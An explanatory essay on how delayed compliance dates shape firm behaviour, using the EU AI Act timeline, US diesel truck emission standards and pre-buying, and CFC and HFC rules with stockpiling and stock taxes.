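# How delayed start dates for AI rules shape firm behaviour in the interim

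## What a transition period is and how a firm can use it

A transition period is the time between the adoption of a rule and the date when firms must start complying with it. Laws that regulate products or businesses usually include one, lasting from a few weeks to several years, because firms need time to change what they make and regulators need time to hire staff and write guidance. During this period, a firm knows roughly what the law will require but does not have to comply yet. Some firms spend the time preparing. Others hurry to sell or launch under the old rules, hold off in case the rule changes, shift their business elsewhere, or try to get the rule rewritten. Economists study this behaviour as "anticipation", and legal scholars study it as part of the theory of "legal transitions". Their evidence comes from fields as different as truck engines and medical liability, and the same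 questions have come up for artificial intelligence since the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024.

### The dates in a law's life

A rule has an adoption date, when a legislature or agency settles its text, and a date of entry into force, when it becomes part of the law. Its duties become binding on the application date, and an authority may investigate and fine from the enforcement date. Sometimes several of these dates fall on the same day.

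An EU regulation normally enters into force 20 days after publication in the Official Journal, but its duties may start much later. In *What is the difference between 'entry into force' and 'date of applicability'*, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, gives the example of a regulation on air operations that entered into force on the third day after publication but applied only from 28 October 2012. Before the application date, nobody can use the new privileges or enforce the new duties. National authorities may draw up certificates in advance if they mark them as valid from that date.

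American agencies distinguish between a rule's effective date and its compliance date, the date by which firms must follow it. Most final rules take effect 30 days after they appear in the Federal Register, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes in *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations*, but the compliance date can be years later. The Food and Drug Administration's *Uniform Compliance Date for Food Labeling Regulations* (2024) sets a single compliance date, 1 January 2028, for labelling rules the agency publishes in 2025 or 2026. Food companies therefore have about three years to comply with a rule published in January 2025, but only about one year if it is published in December 2026.

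The simplest kind of delayed start is one date for everybody. Legislators can also introduce duties in steps (a phase-in), exempt existing products (grandfathering), or start the duties but delay the fines. The EU's AI Act does all of these. *Article 113* sets a general application date of 2 August 2026, with some rules applying earlier and others later. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025. Duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task (large language models are an example), applied from August 2025. Rules for high-risk AI systems, meaning those in sensitive areas such as hiring or in the safety parts of regulated products, will follow in December 2027 and August 2028. The article also delayed Article 101, which covers fines for general-purpose models, so for a year their developers had duties but faced no fines. Enforcement began on 2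 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

Grandfathering under the EU AI Act depends on when a firm places a product on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU. Developers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. AI components of certain large EU IT systems must comply by the end of 2030, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank.

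### Why legislators grant time

Much of the delay has practical causes. A law may refer to technical standards that nobody has written yet, or depend on authorities that governments have not yet appointed. The EU ran into both problems with the AI Act. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that standards and guidance were late and that many member states had not designated a supervisor. It attributes the EU's 2026 decision to postpone the high-risk rules to the missing standards and guidance. Cost is another reason for delay. The food regulator says it sets one date to limit the economic impact of label changes, since a company can then redesign its packaging once for several rules.

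Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argues that lawmakers should change rules less often than they otherwise would, and should sometimes let old equipment stay, because firms' past compliance shrinks the benefit of a change while adjustment still costs money. Suppose an old rule required factories to fit a filter that catches 90 per cent of soot, and a new rule requires 95. A new factory buys the better filter, but an existing one must pay the full price of a replacement to catch five percentage points more.

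Many legal economists are sceptical of such relief. The tax scholar Michael Graetz argued in 1977 that investors can bear the risk of legal change much as they bear market risk. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, extended the argument to regulation of all kinds. If makers of a hazardous product expect relief when the state discovers the hazard, they have less reason to look for it themselves. For a harmful product, and for the same amount of relief to existing owners, Kaplow ranked cash compensation first, grandfathering second and delay last, because a delay also exempts new investment for a while.

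He also usually preferred a weaker rule now to a full rule later. If the gain from each extra degree of strictness shrinks in a straight line to zero at the ideal level, a rule at nine-tenths of that level keeps 99 per cent of the benefit. A delay that gives old investors the same tenth of relief loses roughly a tenth of the benefit.

In *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance*, Hasen (2010) objects that this school treats a change in the law like a change in the weather, when people have reason to rely on what a legislature has enacted. He also cites a political defence of relief by Mark Ramseyer and Minoru Nakazato, who argued that a duty to exempt existing investors frees Congress from the lobbies that want to keep a bad rule. Their argument seems to me the better one, because it explains why relief is so common even where economists think it wasteful.

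Kaplow notes in a footnote that a delay gives firms a reason to speed up new investment so that it qualifies for the old treatment. This reason is strongest when the law also exempts whatever they finish before the new rules take effect. Grandfathering with a cut-off at the day of enactment rewards only past decisions, whereas a cut-off a year later also rewards firms that rush to finish investments in the meantime.

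### Five ways to respond

A firm facing a future rule can act before it takes effect. Buyers of durable equipment bring purchases forward (pre-buying), traders build up inventory (stockpiling), and developers launch before the cut-off. This can produce the opposite of what lawmakers wanted. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, cite a case in which landowners killed endangered animals on their land before a law could forbid building where those animals lived.

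A firm can prepare by redesigning the product, training staff and writing the documents the law will require. It can also wait, which can be reasonable because rules sometimes change before they take effect. On his first day in office in 2017, President Trump told US agencies to postpone by 60 days any published rule that had not yet taken effect. TRG's *Responding To Freeze Memos* (2017), a guide for agency staff, describes such orders as typical of a new administration. In the EU, some firms had already prepared for high-risk duties due to start in August 2026 when the postponement was published nine days before the start date.

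A firm can move out of a rule's reach by withholding a product from the jurisdiction, shifting production abroad, or altering the product until it falls outside the legal definition. It can also lobby for repeal, less strict wording or a later start date. Firms sometimes lobby to keep a rule that rivals want repealed.

### The arithmetic for one firm

A hypothetical firm with one product can prepare for a rule now for 6 million. Preparing in the last few months costs 10 million, because consultants charge more and engineers have to drop other work. With probability *p*, legislators drop the rule before it applies, and a firm that waited pays nothing. In this example, the law also permanently exempts any product on the market before the application date, and launching early, with less testing, costs 3 million.

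| Choice | Cost if the rule binds (millions) | Cost if legislators drop it (millions) | Expected cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait, then prepare late | 10 | 0 | 10(1 − *p*) |
| Launch early for the exemption | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without the exemption, preparing now is cheaper on average only if 6 is less than 10(1 − *p*), so only if *p*, the chance of repeal, is under 40 per cent. At a 30 per cent chance of repeal, waiting costs 7 million on average, so the firm prepares. At 50 per cent, waiting costs 5 million, so the firm waits. For any other costs, the threshold is one minus the ratio of the early cost to the late cost. A regulator who makes early preparation cheaper, for instance by publishing guidance sooner, therefore raises the chance of repeal at which firms still prepare.

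That threshold is lower if the firm can leave the market. If the market earns it only 8 million, it would leave rather than spend 10 million at the last minute. Waiting has an expected cost of 8(1 − *p*) million, so preparing now is worthwhile only if *p* is under 25 per cent.

With the exemption restored, if the rule is certain to bind, rushing costs 7 million less than preparing late and 3 million less than preparing early. Rushing is cheaper than waiting as long as the chance of repeal is below 70 per cent, and preparing early is never the cheapest choice, whatever the chance of repeal. A temporary exemption gives a much weaker incentive to rush. If the firm must still comply two years later at the planned cost of 6 million, rushing costs a total of 9 million, which is more than preparing early and only slightly less than preparing late.

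Lobbying that raises *p* by 20 points is worth 2 million to a firm that is waiting, because it cuts the chance of a 10 million bill by 20 points. It saves nothing for a firm that has already spent 6 million preparing, and may even hurt it. The prepared firm is 4 million ahead of a rival that waited if the rule binds, and 6 million behind if legislators drop it. The same 20 points therefore worsen its expected position against that rival by 2 million, which gives it some reason to lobby for the rule.

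These incentives reinforce one another. When firms expect a delay, fewer prepare, and every unprepared firm gains from a delay. Legislators may then hear from an industry that really is unready, partly because it expected them to postpone the rules. These calculations leave out competition over release dates. When several developers are racing, each one's haste changes how much the others stand to lose by taking care.

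### How researchers detect early action

The usual method is to estimate what would have happened without the rule and compare that with what did happen around the start date. The economists Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins predicted monthly sales of heavy trucks in America from the oil price, national income, the year and the month, then looked at how actual sales differed. They found a spike just before a 2007 smog standard took effect and a slump of about the same size just after. The matching slump suggests that buyers moved up their purchases, since a spike alone could be a boom in trade. If sales then return to the predicted level, the rule has changed the timing of purchases far more than their number.

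When a rule covers some places or firms and not others, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the unregulated group from the change in the regulated group. This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. It also assumes "no anticipation", meaning that the regulated group did not act on the rule before it took effect.

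Suppose two regions each buy 100 machines a month, and a rule is due to bind in one of them. Buyers there bring 20 purchases forward, so sales are 120 in the last month before the rule and 80 in the first month after, while the other region stays at 100. Comparing the change in sales across the two regions gives a fall of 40. But sales in the first month were only 20 below what they would have been, and over the two months buyers took 200 machines, the same as without the rule. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, calculates the true effect as the measured effect, plus the anticipation effect in the period before, minus any divergence that would have happened anyway. Here that is −40 + 20 − 0, or −20.

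Ignoring early action can also lead a study to understate a rule's effect. Malani and Reif studied US states that capped punitive damages, the extra sums courts award to punish a defendant, which lowered doctors' exposure to lawsuits. The number of doctors began to rise well before the caps took effect. When Malani and Reif ignored this early rise, they estimated that the caps increased the supply of doctors by 1.1 per cent. When they treated it as anticipation, they estimated an increase of 1.5 to 2.6 per cent, plus a further 0.9 to 1.9 per cent in each of the two years before the reform. The understatement occurs when early action points the same way as the rule's later effect, because the "before" figure then already contains part of that effect.

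The size of the mistake depends on how many people expected the rule. Gong (2022), in *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior*, calculated limits on this mistake by assuming that early reactions are no larger than the eventual effect. He applied them to a programme that paid older teachers to retire early. Teachers who expected the offer might have slackened beforehand and lowered their pupils' results, making the programme look better than it was. Ignoring this could overstate the effect on results by up to 30 per cent, but the finding of an effect held even if about three quarters of eligible teachers had expected the programme.

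A researcher cannot tell from any of this whether an early change is anticipation. States might have capped damages because of something already happening to the supply of doctors, and the data before the reform would look the same. Fenaroli allows for both explanations at once and works out how large each would have to be to overturn a result. She tried this on Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance scheme for older people, which the government announced two years before it began. Patients may have put off buying medicines until the cover started. The finding that the scheme raised drug spending was less robust once she allowed for this, but it held as long as other differences between the groups grew no larger than they had been before.

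Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, point out that the no-anticipation assumption is oddly worded. Taken literally, it states that the future cannot affect the past, which is always true. Researchers are concerned about the effect of the plan to introduce a policy. The paper therefore treats the decision to introduce a policy and its introduction as separate causes, each with its own effect. For a law with a transition period, that means examining the effects of adoption and of the application date separately.

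Early reactions to a rule also affect the choice of baseline. A common remedy is to compare the period after the rule with a time before anyone could have reacted. This works if adoption came as a surprise, but adoption is often expected. Malani and Reif found newspapers discussing damage caps years before states adopted them, and the New York City school-funding reform that Fenaroli examined had no clear announcement date because of the long litigation before it.

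## Diesel trucks: buying ahead of smog rules

Heavy trucks in the United States are the best-documented case of pre-buying, and it happened again in 2026. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which react in sunlight with vapours from fuels and solvents to form ground-level ozone, the main irritant in smog. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much NOx and soot an engine may emit, but only new engines have to meet a new limit. A fleet that buys a truck under the old limit can legally run it for as long as it lasts, and a diesel engine can last 30 years. Because EPA adopts its limits years before they apply, fleets that expect cleaner trucks to cost more have plenty of time to buy dirtier ones first.

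### Why fleets buy early

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, model the incentive to buy early among competing haulage firms. A firm buys a truck if the truck's expected lifetime profit, discounted to today, at least covers its price. It retires the truck when running costs, which rise with age, reach the freight income the truck earns. When a standard makes new trucks more expensive, firms buy fewer, the fleet shrinks and ages, and freight rates rise until a new truck is worth buying again. If firms discount future income at rate *r* and a truck lasts *T* years, yearly income per truck must rise by the price increase times r/(1 − e^(−rT)). At 5 per cent and 15 years, a standard that adds $10,000 to the price raises that income by about $950 a year.

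A firm that buys just before the standard applies pays the old price and later earns the higher freight rates. Its rivals have the same incentive, so they buy early too. The extra trucks lower freight rates for a while, and firms stop adding trucks when the poor earnings of the first years cancel out the better earnings that follow. A bigger price increase causes a bigger spike in sales. Purchases cluster just before the start date because a firm that buys sooner spends longer in the glut and gets fewer years at the higher rates. The market settles at the same number of trucks whether or not firms anticipated the standard, so the model predicts a slump in sales as large as the spike, on top of the fall that a higher price would cause anyway.

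Fuel-economy standards give fleets much less reason to buy early than smog rules do, because the truck's owner gets the fuel savings. Under its greenhouse gas standards for 2019 to 2027 models, EPA expected those savings to repay the higher purchase price within several years. A fleet that pays for lower NOx gets almost nothing back, since the benefit of cleaner air is spread across the public.

The model assumes that makers can build as many trucks as fleets want and that fleets can pay for them, but neither is always true. Kenny Vieth of ACT Research, a firm that forecasts truck sales, told Heavy Duty Trucking that fleets would buy early, ahead of the 2027 standard, if they were profitable at the time, as they had been in 2006.

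### The October 2002 deadline

EPA had set a tighter emissions limit for 2004 diesel engines. In a court settlement over engines that emitted too much NOx at certain driving speeds, most makers agreed to meet it from October 2002, more than a year early. *EPA Ruling Backfires, Spurs Sales of Diesel Trucks* (Randall, 2002), a note from an advocacy group opposed to the rule, cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that haulage firms were rushing to buy trucks before the change. The new engines were expected to cost $3,000 to $5,000 more, use more fuel and perhaps break down more often.

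Lam and Bausell (2007), in *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation*, studied truck production in the United States and Canada from 1992 to 2003 and found that it rose by 20 to 23 per cent in the six months before the deadline. They did not look for a matching slump afterwards.

Later work has not supported them. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins saw no strong sign of pre-buying in 2002. Consultants at ERM compared truck sales with sales of cars and light trucks, and found truck sales 21 per cent lower than expected in the six months before October 2002 and 23 per cent lower in the six months after. Both the earlier and later results could be right, because trucking was doing badly in 2002 and a modest pre-buy could have lifted production from a low level while truck sales still lagged behind car sales. But that is a guess, and 2002 alone is weak evidence.

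### The 2007 standard

In 2001 EPA adopted a much larger cut in emission limits for model year 2007 engines. The soot limit fell from 0.1 to 0.01 grams per horsepower-hour (a unit of engine work), and the NOx limit fell from 2.4 to 0.2. To meet the soot limit, makers fitted exhaust filters that many haulage firms had never used. EPA expected the changes to add $3,230 to the price of a heavy truck in the early years and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Industry analysts and truck makers talked of surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000 on trucks that could cost well over $100,000.

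The trade press expected a pre-buy, and some analysts advised fleets to join in. Work Truck's *New emissions rules promise disruption in truck sales* reported in 2006 that monthly orders for Class 8 trucks, the heaviest weight class, had reached a record 43,100. ACT Research forecast that makers would build 358,000 heavy trucks in 2006 and 207,000 in 2007. By March 2007, analysts put the pre-buy at about 55,000 trucks, many bought by large for-hire fleets, according to *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007). Dealers had also stocked up on trucks with 2006 engines.

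Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins estimated the size of the spike and the slump. Their sales model, fitted to monthly Class 8 figures from 1991 to 2015, explained 86 per cent of the variation, and they dated the start of the standard to July 2007. In the seven months before, fleets bought about 4,450 more trucks a month than predicted, or about 31,000 in total. In the seven months after, they bought about 5,200 fewer a month, or about 37,000 in total. The increase and the decrease are not statistically different in size, as the model predicts.

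Despite the match, the monthly estimates vary widely with the window chosen. When the two economists shortened the window from seven months to five, their estimate for the months before the rule took effect fell to about 2,250 trucks a month. With six months, it rose to about 7,400. These estimates put the total between about 11,000 and 44,000 trucks. The economists attribute the variation to the oil price, which rose by 66 per cent during 2007 and whose effect is hard to separate from the rule's.

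Another weakness of their method is that it partly builds in the match between spike and slump. The model gives every calendar year its own average, so its errors within 2007 have to add up to zero. If truck sales fell during 2007 for any reason, the early months would come out high and the late months low by about the same amount. The model would also miss a boom that lasted all through 2006, because it would count the extra sales as part of that year's average.

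### How many trucks did fleets bring forward?

Freeman, Robo and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales* (2022). They wrote the study at the consultancy ERM for three environmental groups that wanted to know whether engine standards reduced factory employment. They used difference-in-differences to compare heavy-duty vehicles with cars and light trucks, the unregulated group, and treated January 2007 as the standard's start date.

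Sales of medium and heavy trucks were 38 per cent higher than expected in the second half of 2006, and production was 65 per cent higher. Neither was significantly lower than expected in the first half of 2007. Freeman and colleagues argue that a true pre-buy requires a slump after the spike, so they attribute the 2006 boom to other causes. They found no effect on factory employment. The truck dealers' association, NADA, blames pre-buying in the 2000s for swings in employment and some business failures.

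Their results for Class 8 trucks alone look much more like pre-buying. Sales were 45 per cent higher than expected in the twelve months before January 2007 and 23 per cent lower than expected in the twelve months after. Freeman and colleagues doubt that the standard explains this, because the slump began only in the second half of 2007 and truck sales have peaked before every recession since the early 1970s. The recession that began around the start of 2008 could have caused the fall. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins controlled for national income in the same quarter, but that would not capture a downturn that reaches truck makers before the wider economy.

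Freeman and colleagues also reviewed earlier estimates from NERA Economic Consulting (2008), EPA contractors (2021) and ACT Research (2022). The team thought the disagreement among these estimates was a reason to distrust them all.

| Study | Assumed start of the standard | Trucks brought forward | Shortfall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERA | January 2007 | 119,000 over 24 months | 183,000 over 24 months |
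| Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins | July 2007 | 31,000 over 7 months | 37,000 over 7 months |
| EPA's contractors | January 2007 | none found | 15,400 over 6 months |
| ACT Research | April 2007 | 147,000 over 21 months (Classes 6 to 8) | assumed equal |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what each study counts as normal sales. NERA assumed that normal sales grew by 2 per cent a year from 1995 and counted everything above that as pre-buying, so its figure includes the whole freight boom of 2006, and its estimate of the later shortfall includes the recession of 2008. EPA's contractors found low sales in early 2007, while Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found high sales in the same months. Sales in those six months were in fact close to average, at about 87,300 Class 8 trucks, or 14,550 a month, against a 25-year average of 14,367. They were lower than in 2006 but higher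 than in the rest of 2007, so each study's result depended on which period it used for comparison.

Dealers' stocks may explain the six-month gap that troubled Freeman and colleagues. In late 2006, production was further above normal than sales were, as one would expect if dealers were building up stock. They could then keep selling trucks with old engines for months after makers switched to the new ones, which would delay the slump in sales.

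On balance, fleets pre-bought in 2006. The spike appears even in the study that attributes least to the rule, and trade reporters described it at the time. The new engines were also more expensive and less familiar than those of 1998, 2002 or 2010, when neither team found a similar pattern. Funding is a poor guide to the findings here, since Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found a pre-buy while working as economists at the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for strict truck standards. The size of the pre-buy is much less certain. The analysts' estimate of 55,000 trucks would be nearly four months of average sales, and both the standard and the recession contributed to the slump.

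### What early buying did to the air

The trucks that fleets buy early are dirtier than those they would have bought later. But the extra trucks lower freight rates, which pushes the oldest and dirtiest trucks off the road sooner. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins show that either effect can be larger, so pre-buying can raise or lower pollution overall.

Suppose fleets buy 100 trucks that each emit 2 tons of NOx a year, instead of waiting two years to buy trucks that emit 1 ton. The early purchases let 60 old trucks, which each emit 5 tons a year, retire two years sooner. During those two years, the new trucks add 200 tons a year and the early retirements remove 300, for a total saving of 200 tons. Over the next ten years, each of the 100 trucks emits 1 ton a year more than the cleaner model would have, which adds 1,000 tons. Pre-buying therefore raises pollution by 800 tons. If the new standard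 had cut emissions only from 2 tons to 1.9, the later increase would have been 100 tons, and pre-buying would have reduced pollution by 100 tons overall. So pre-buying does the most harm ahead of the strictest standards, which are also the most likely to cause it.

The two economists did not measure the net effect for 2007. Lohawala, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards*, come closest to doing so. They rebuilt the model EPA had used to forecast the rule's effects and replaced its assumptions with what had happened by 2022. They found that sales brought forward before 2007 made very little difference to emissions in 2022. But a truck bought in 2006 was sixteen years old by then, so the 2022 result leaves out the years when it was driven most.

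EPA's biggest mistake was overestimating how quickly owners would scrap old trucks. It also underestimated how many miles those trucks would cover. The lifelong exemption for old trucks therefore affected air quality in 2022 more than a rush of purchases in the last year before the standard.

### The 2027 standard

EPA adopted its next cut to the NOx limit in December 2022, to start with model year 2027. The cut is up to 82.5 per cent, from 0.2 grams to 0.035, according to Xie (2023), *U.S. heavy-duty vehicle NOX standards*. EPA also lengthened the warranties that makers must offer and the "useful life", the period over which an engine has to stay within the limit. Dealers expected these changes to add $20,000 to $25,000 to the price of a truck, according to NADA's *EPA's NOx Emissions Rule Could Backfire with Major Consequences for Dealers*. That is at least twice the increase the industry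 feared in 2007.

Then the rule became uncertain. In March 2025 the new head of EPA, Lee Zeldin, announced a review. That August the American Trucking Associations and other haulage groups asked for a delay until 2031. EPA kept the 2027 start but promised changes (Cannon, 2025, *EPA won't delay 2027 NOx rule, but plans 'major changes'*).

EPA proposed amendments to the rule on 9 July 2026, less than six months before the start of 2027. The proposal would keep the NOx limit. According to FleetOwner's *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*, EPA would drop the longer warranty requirement, postpone the longer useful-life requirement, and let makers pay a penalty to sell engines that miss the limit. In its fact sheet, *Proposed Rule* (2026), EPA estimates savings of up to $6,000 a truck and says that nearly 90 per cent of the NOx reductions would remain. NRDC (2026) and seven other environmental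 groups argued in joint comments that the amendments would badly weaken the rule. A group of states and cities also objected, in comments published by the California Attorney General (2026).

Meanwhile, truck makers had sold every 2026 production slot by early September, and August orders had fallen from their summer highs, Fisher (2026) reported in *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out*. In the model, buying peaks in the last weeks before the start date. In 2026, factories ran out of capacity about four months before that date, so fleets that waited for the final rule could no longer get a 2026 slot.

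The remaining fleets mostly waited. Heavy Duty Trucking's *EPA 2027 Uncertainty Slows Truck Orders* (2026) described buyers whose freight income was improving but who did not know what a 2027 truck would cost or when they could get one. *ACT: Final Class 8 order numbers down 44% in October y/y* (Guthrie, 2026) reported that ACT's final count of Class 8 orders for October was 44 per cent lower than a year earlier.

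Orders jumped to 57,100 in November, the highest monthly total on record. Lockridge (2026), in *Class 8 Truck Orders Roar Back in November*, suggests that some fleets had given up waiting for EPA and ordered trucks they badly needed. Orders averaged 35,400 a month over October and November, which implies only about 13,700 in October. A second forecaster, FTR, counted 30 per cent more orders from September to November than in the same months of 2025.

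The November record differs from the 2006 record, even though both came shortly before a standard was due. With the 2026 slots gone, most of these orders were for trucks that makers will build in 2027. The surge seems to reflect purchases that fleets had put off in October, together with strong freight rates and the pent-up demand that De Lombaerde (2026) describes in *Class 8 truck orders soar after October swoon*. Within a year, the same rule led some fleets to buy early and others to hold back.

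EPA had not issued the final rule by 4 December 2026, when both reports appeared. Makers have had to choose their engines without it, and are divided over the penalties. FleetOwner's *EPA 2027 updates* (2026) reported in late November that new engines could be weeks away, depending on the brand.

### Phase-ins, credits and penalties

Pre-buying comes from a sudden jump in price, so the usual remedies are meant to shrink it. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins recommend phasing standards in or rewarding makers who comply early. EPA had phased in the NOx part of the 2007 standard: only half of new engines had to meet 0.2 grams from 2007 to 2009, and all of them from 2010. Makers could average across their engines, so most built every engine to about 1.2 grams and put off the costlier exhaust treatment until 2010. The soot limit was not phased in, and the unfamiliar filters arrived all at once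 in 2007. Neither Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins nor Freeman and colleagues found a pre-buy before 2010. Dealers remember one, however, and a deep recession would have hidden it.

Early-compliance credits reward makers for selling engines cleaner than the current limit before a new limit applies. A maker can use the credits later to cover engines that miss the new limit. Suppose a maker sells 1,000 engines at 0.1 grams while the limit is still 0.2. It earns 100 units of credit. Once the limit is 0.035, each further engine at 0.1 grams uses up 0.065 units, so the credits cover about 1,500 of them. The credits encourage the maker to sell cleaner trucks during the transition period, when a pre-buy would otherwise put more trucks built to the old limit on the road. They also let it spread the price rise over several years. The drawback is that those 1,500 engines are dirtier than the new limit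 allows. If the maker would have sold the 1,000 clean engines anyway, the credits only weaken the standard.

A non-conformance penalty is a payment for each engine that misses the limit. According to DieselNet's *US EPA proposes to relax 2027 emission requirements for heavy-duty engines* (2026), the penalties in the July proposal would let makers keep selling such engines for a time. This would cap the price increase, because a buyer would never have to pay more than the cost of the old engine plus the penalty. It would also keep a maker with a late or faulty design in business.

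The effect of a penalty depends on its size. Suppose one maker spends $10,000 a truck on a compliant engine and a slower rival would have to spend $15,000. If the penalty is $8,000 a truck, the rival can keep selling old engines and undercut the first maker by $2,000. If it is $12,000, the rival can still sell trucks, but its $2,000 disadvantage gives it a reason to catch up. American law requires EPA to set penalties that leave compliant makers at no disadvantage, and to raise them over time.

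If EPA had announced penalties along with the standard in 2022, fleets could have counted on a smaller price jump and makers could have planned around it. By July 2026, makers had already designed their engines, and many fleets had bought trucks to beat a deadline that may turn out to be less strict than they expected.

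## Refrigerants and the ozone layer: stockpiles and early switching

Refrigerant gas keeps for years in a steel cylinder, so a trader can buy it before a rule starts and sell it afterwards at a higher price. A truck bought early has to be put to work at once because it earns nothing while parked. Governments first limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, and then hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses and do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate.

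### The Montreal Protocol

For much of the twentieth century, manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight frees their chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer above Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limits each country's consumption of CFCs, defined as production plus imports minus exports.

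Rich countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to freeze CFC consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by 20 per cent from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998. Developing countries could wait ten years longer. The treaty also banned members from buying CFCs from countries that stayed out, so producers gained little by moving to those countries. Governments then brought the dates forward twice, at meetings in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992.

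| Year | 1987 text | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 80 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

*CFC consumption allowed in rich countries, as a percentage of the 1986 level. Small exemptions for essential uses remained after 1996.*

A firm that put off preparing in the hope of a later deadline therefore guessed wrong. Members could tighten the treaty's cuts in chemicals it already covered without a new round of ratification, which made a stricter rule more likely than a repeal. Some users switched well ahead of the schedule. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, gave up CFC solvents by early 1992, partly by soldering circuit boards in ways that needed no cleaning afterwards.

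Producers could also move faster than the regulator wanted. DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, planned to stop production for rich countries at the end of 1994. In December 1993 EPA asked it to continue through 1995 because officials feared car owners would run out of coolant for their air conditioners.

### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by damaging the ozone layer, but it spent the next decade opposing limits. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s and largely gave up around 1980, when new American rules seemed unlikely. In September 1986 an industry lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, backed an international limit on CFCs, and so did DuPont. The company said it could bring substitutes to market in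 about five years if regulation gave customers a reason to pay for them.

The business scholars James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont backed the Montreal Protocol because it stood to gain. CFCs were a cheap commodity with thin margins and made up only about 2 per cent of the company's sales. Substitutes would sell for several times as much, and few rivals had the laboratories to develop them. An American law alone would have left foreign markets to European producers, whereas a treaty would bind them too. The argument is plausible, because a firm that is ready for a rule gains when the rule binds its unprepared rivals.

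The commercial explanation fits DuPont's position in 1986 better than its position in 1988. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Within three weeks a panel led by NASA had reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere as well, and DuPont had announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether. Its commercial prospects had hardly changed in that time, but the new evidence had increased the risk of lawsuits and of breaking its 1975 promise. DuPont's lead in substitutes was also modest, since its British rival ICI started making HFC-134a, the main replacement coolant, at about the same time.

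Commercial advantage probably explains why DuPont could accept limits and wanted them to be international. But the advantage existed only because governments were going to act. When DuPont did not expect limits, it dropped its research on substitutes, since nobody would pay more for them while CFCs were cheap and legal.

### Taxing the stocks

The United States carried out the treaty with tradable permits. EPA gave "allowances" to companies that had produced or imported the chemicals in the baseline years, and nobody could exceed the limit without one (Pan, 2025, *IGas Holdings, Inc., et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency*). Such a limit raises the price, so anyone who stockpiles the chemicals beforehand makes a profit.

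Congress added a tax on top of the permits from 1 January 1990. The rate was $1.37 a pound for CFC-11, a common CFC, and was scaled for other chemicals by their power to destroy ozone relative to CFC-11, so the tax on a solvent four fifths as destructive was about $1.10 a pound. Dealers who held the chemicals for sale and factories that held them for use in manufacturing also paid the tax on their stocks as of that day, and paid the difference each time the rate rose.

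Suppose a dealer bought 10,000 pounds of CFC-12, a coolant with an ozone-depletion weight of one, in December 1992, when the tax was $1.67 a pound. The tax rose to $3.35 on 1 January 1993, and the dealer owed the difference of $1.68 a pound, or $16,800, on the stock. That brought the total to the same $3.35 a pound as on gas bought in January, so the dealer saved no tax by buying early.

The stock tax captures only the part of the price rise caused by the CFC tax. If a tighter cap makes the gas scarcer and adds another $2 a pound, the dealer keeps that $2. The stock tax also did not apply to gas that building owners held for their own cooling systems. A high tax makes smuggling profitable, and by the mid-1990s American customs officers were pursuing CFCs smuggled through Miami and other ports.

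### Europe's HFC stockpile

An HFC can warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In April 2014 the EU adopted a regulation to cut HFC sales in steps to 21 per cent of their earlier level by 2030. From 1 January 2015, it limits the amount that producers and importers may place on the market each year. The limit is measured in tonnes of CO2-equivalent, so a tonne of a gas that warms the climate more uses up more of a firm's quota.

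Clearing customs counts as placing a gas on the market, so any HFC imported in December 2014 was permanently exempt from the quota, even if it was sold on years later. The EU had no tax on stocks to offset this advantage.

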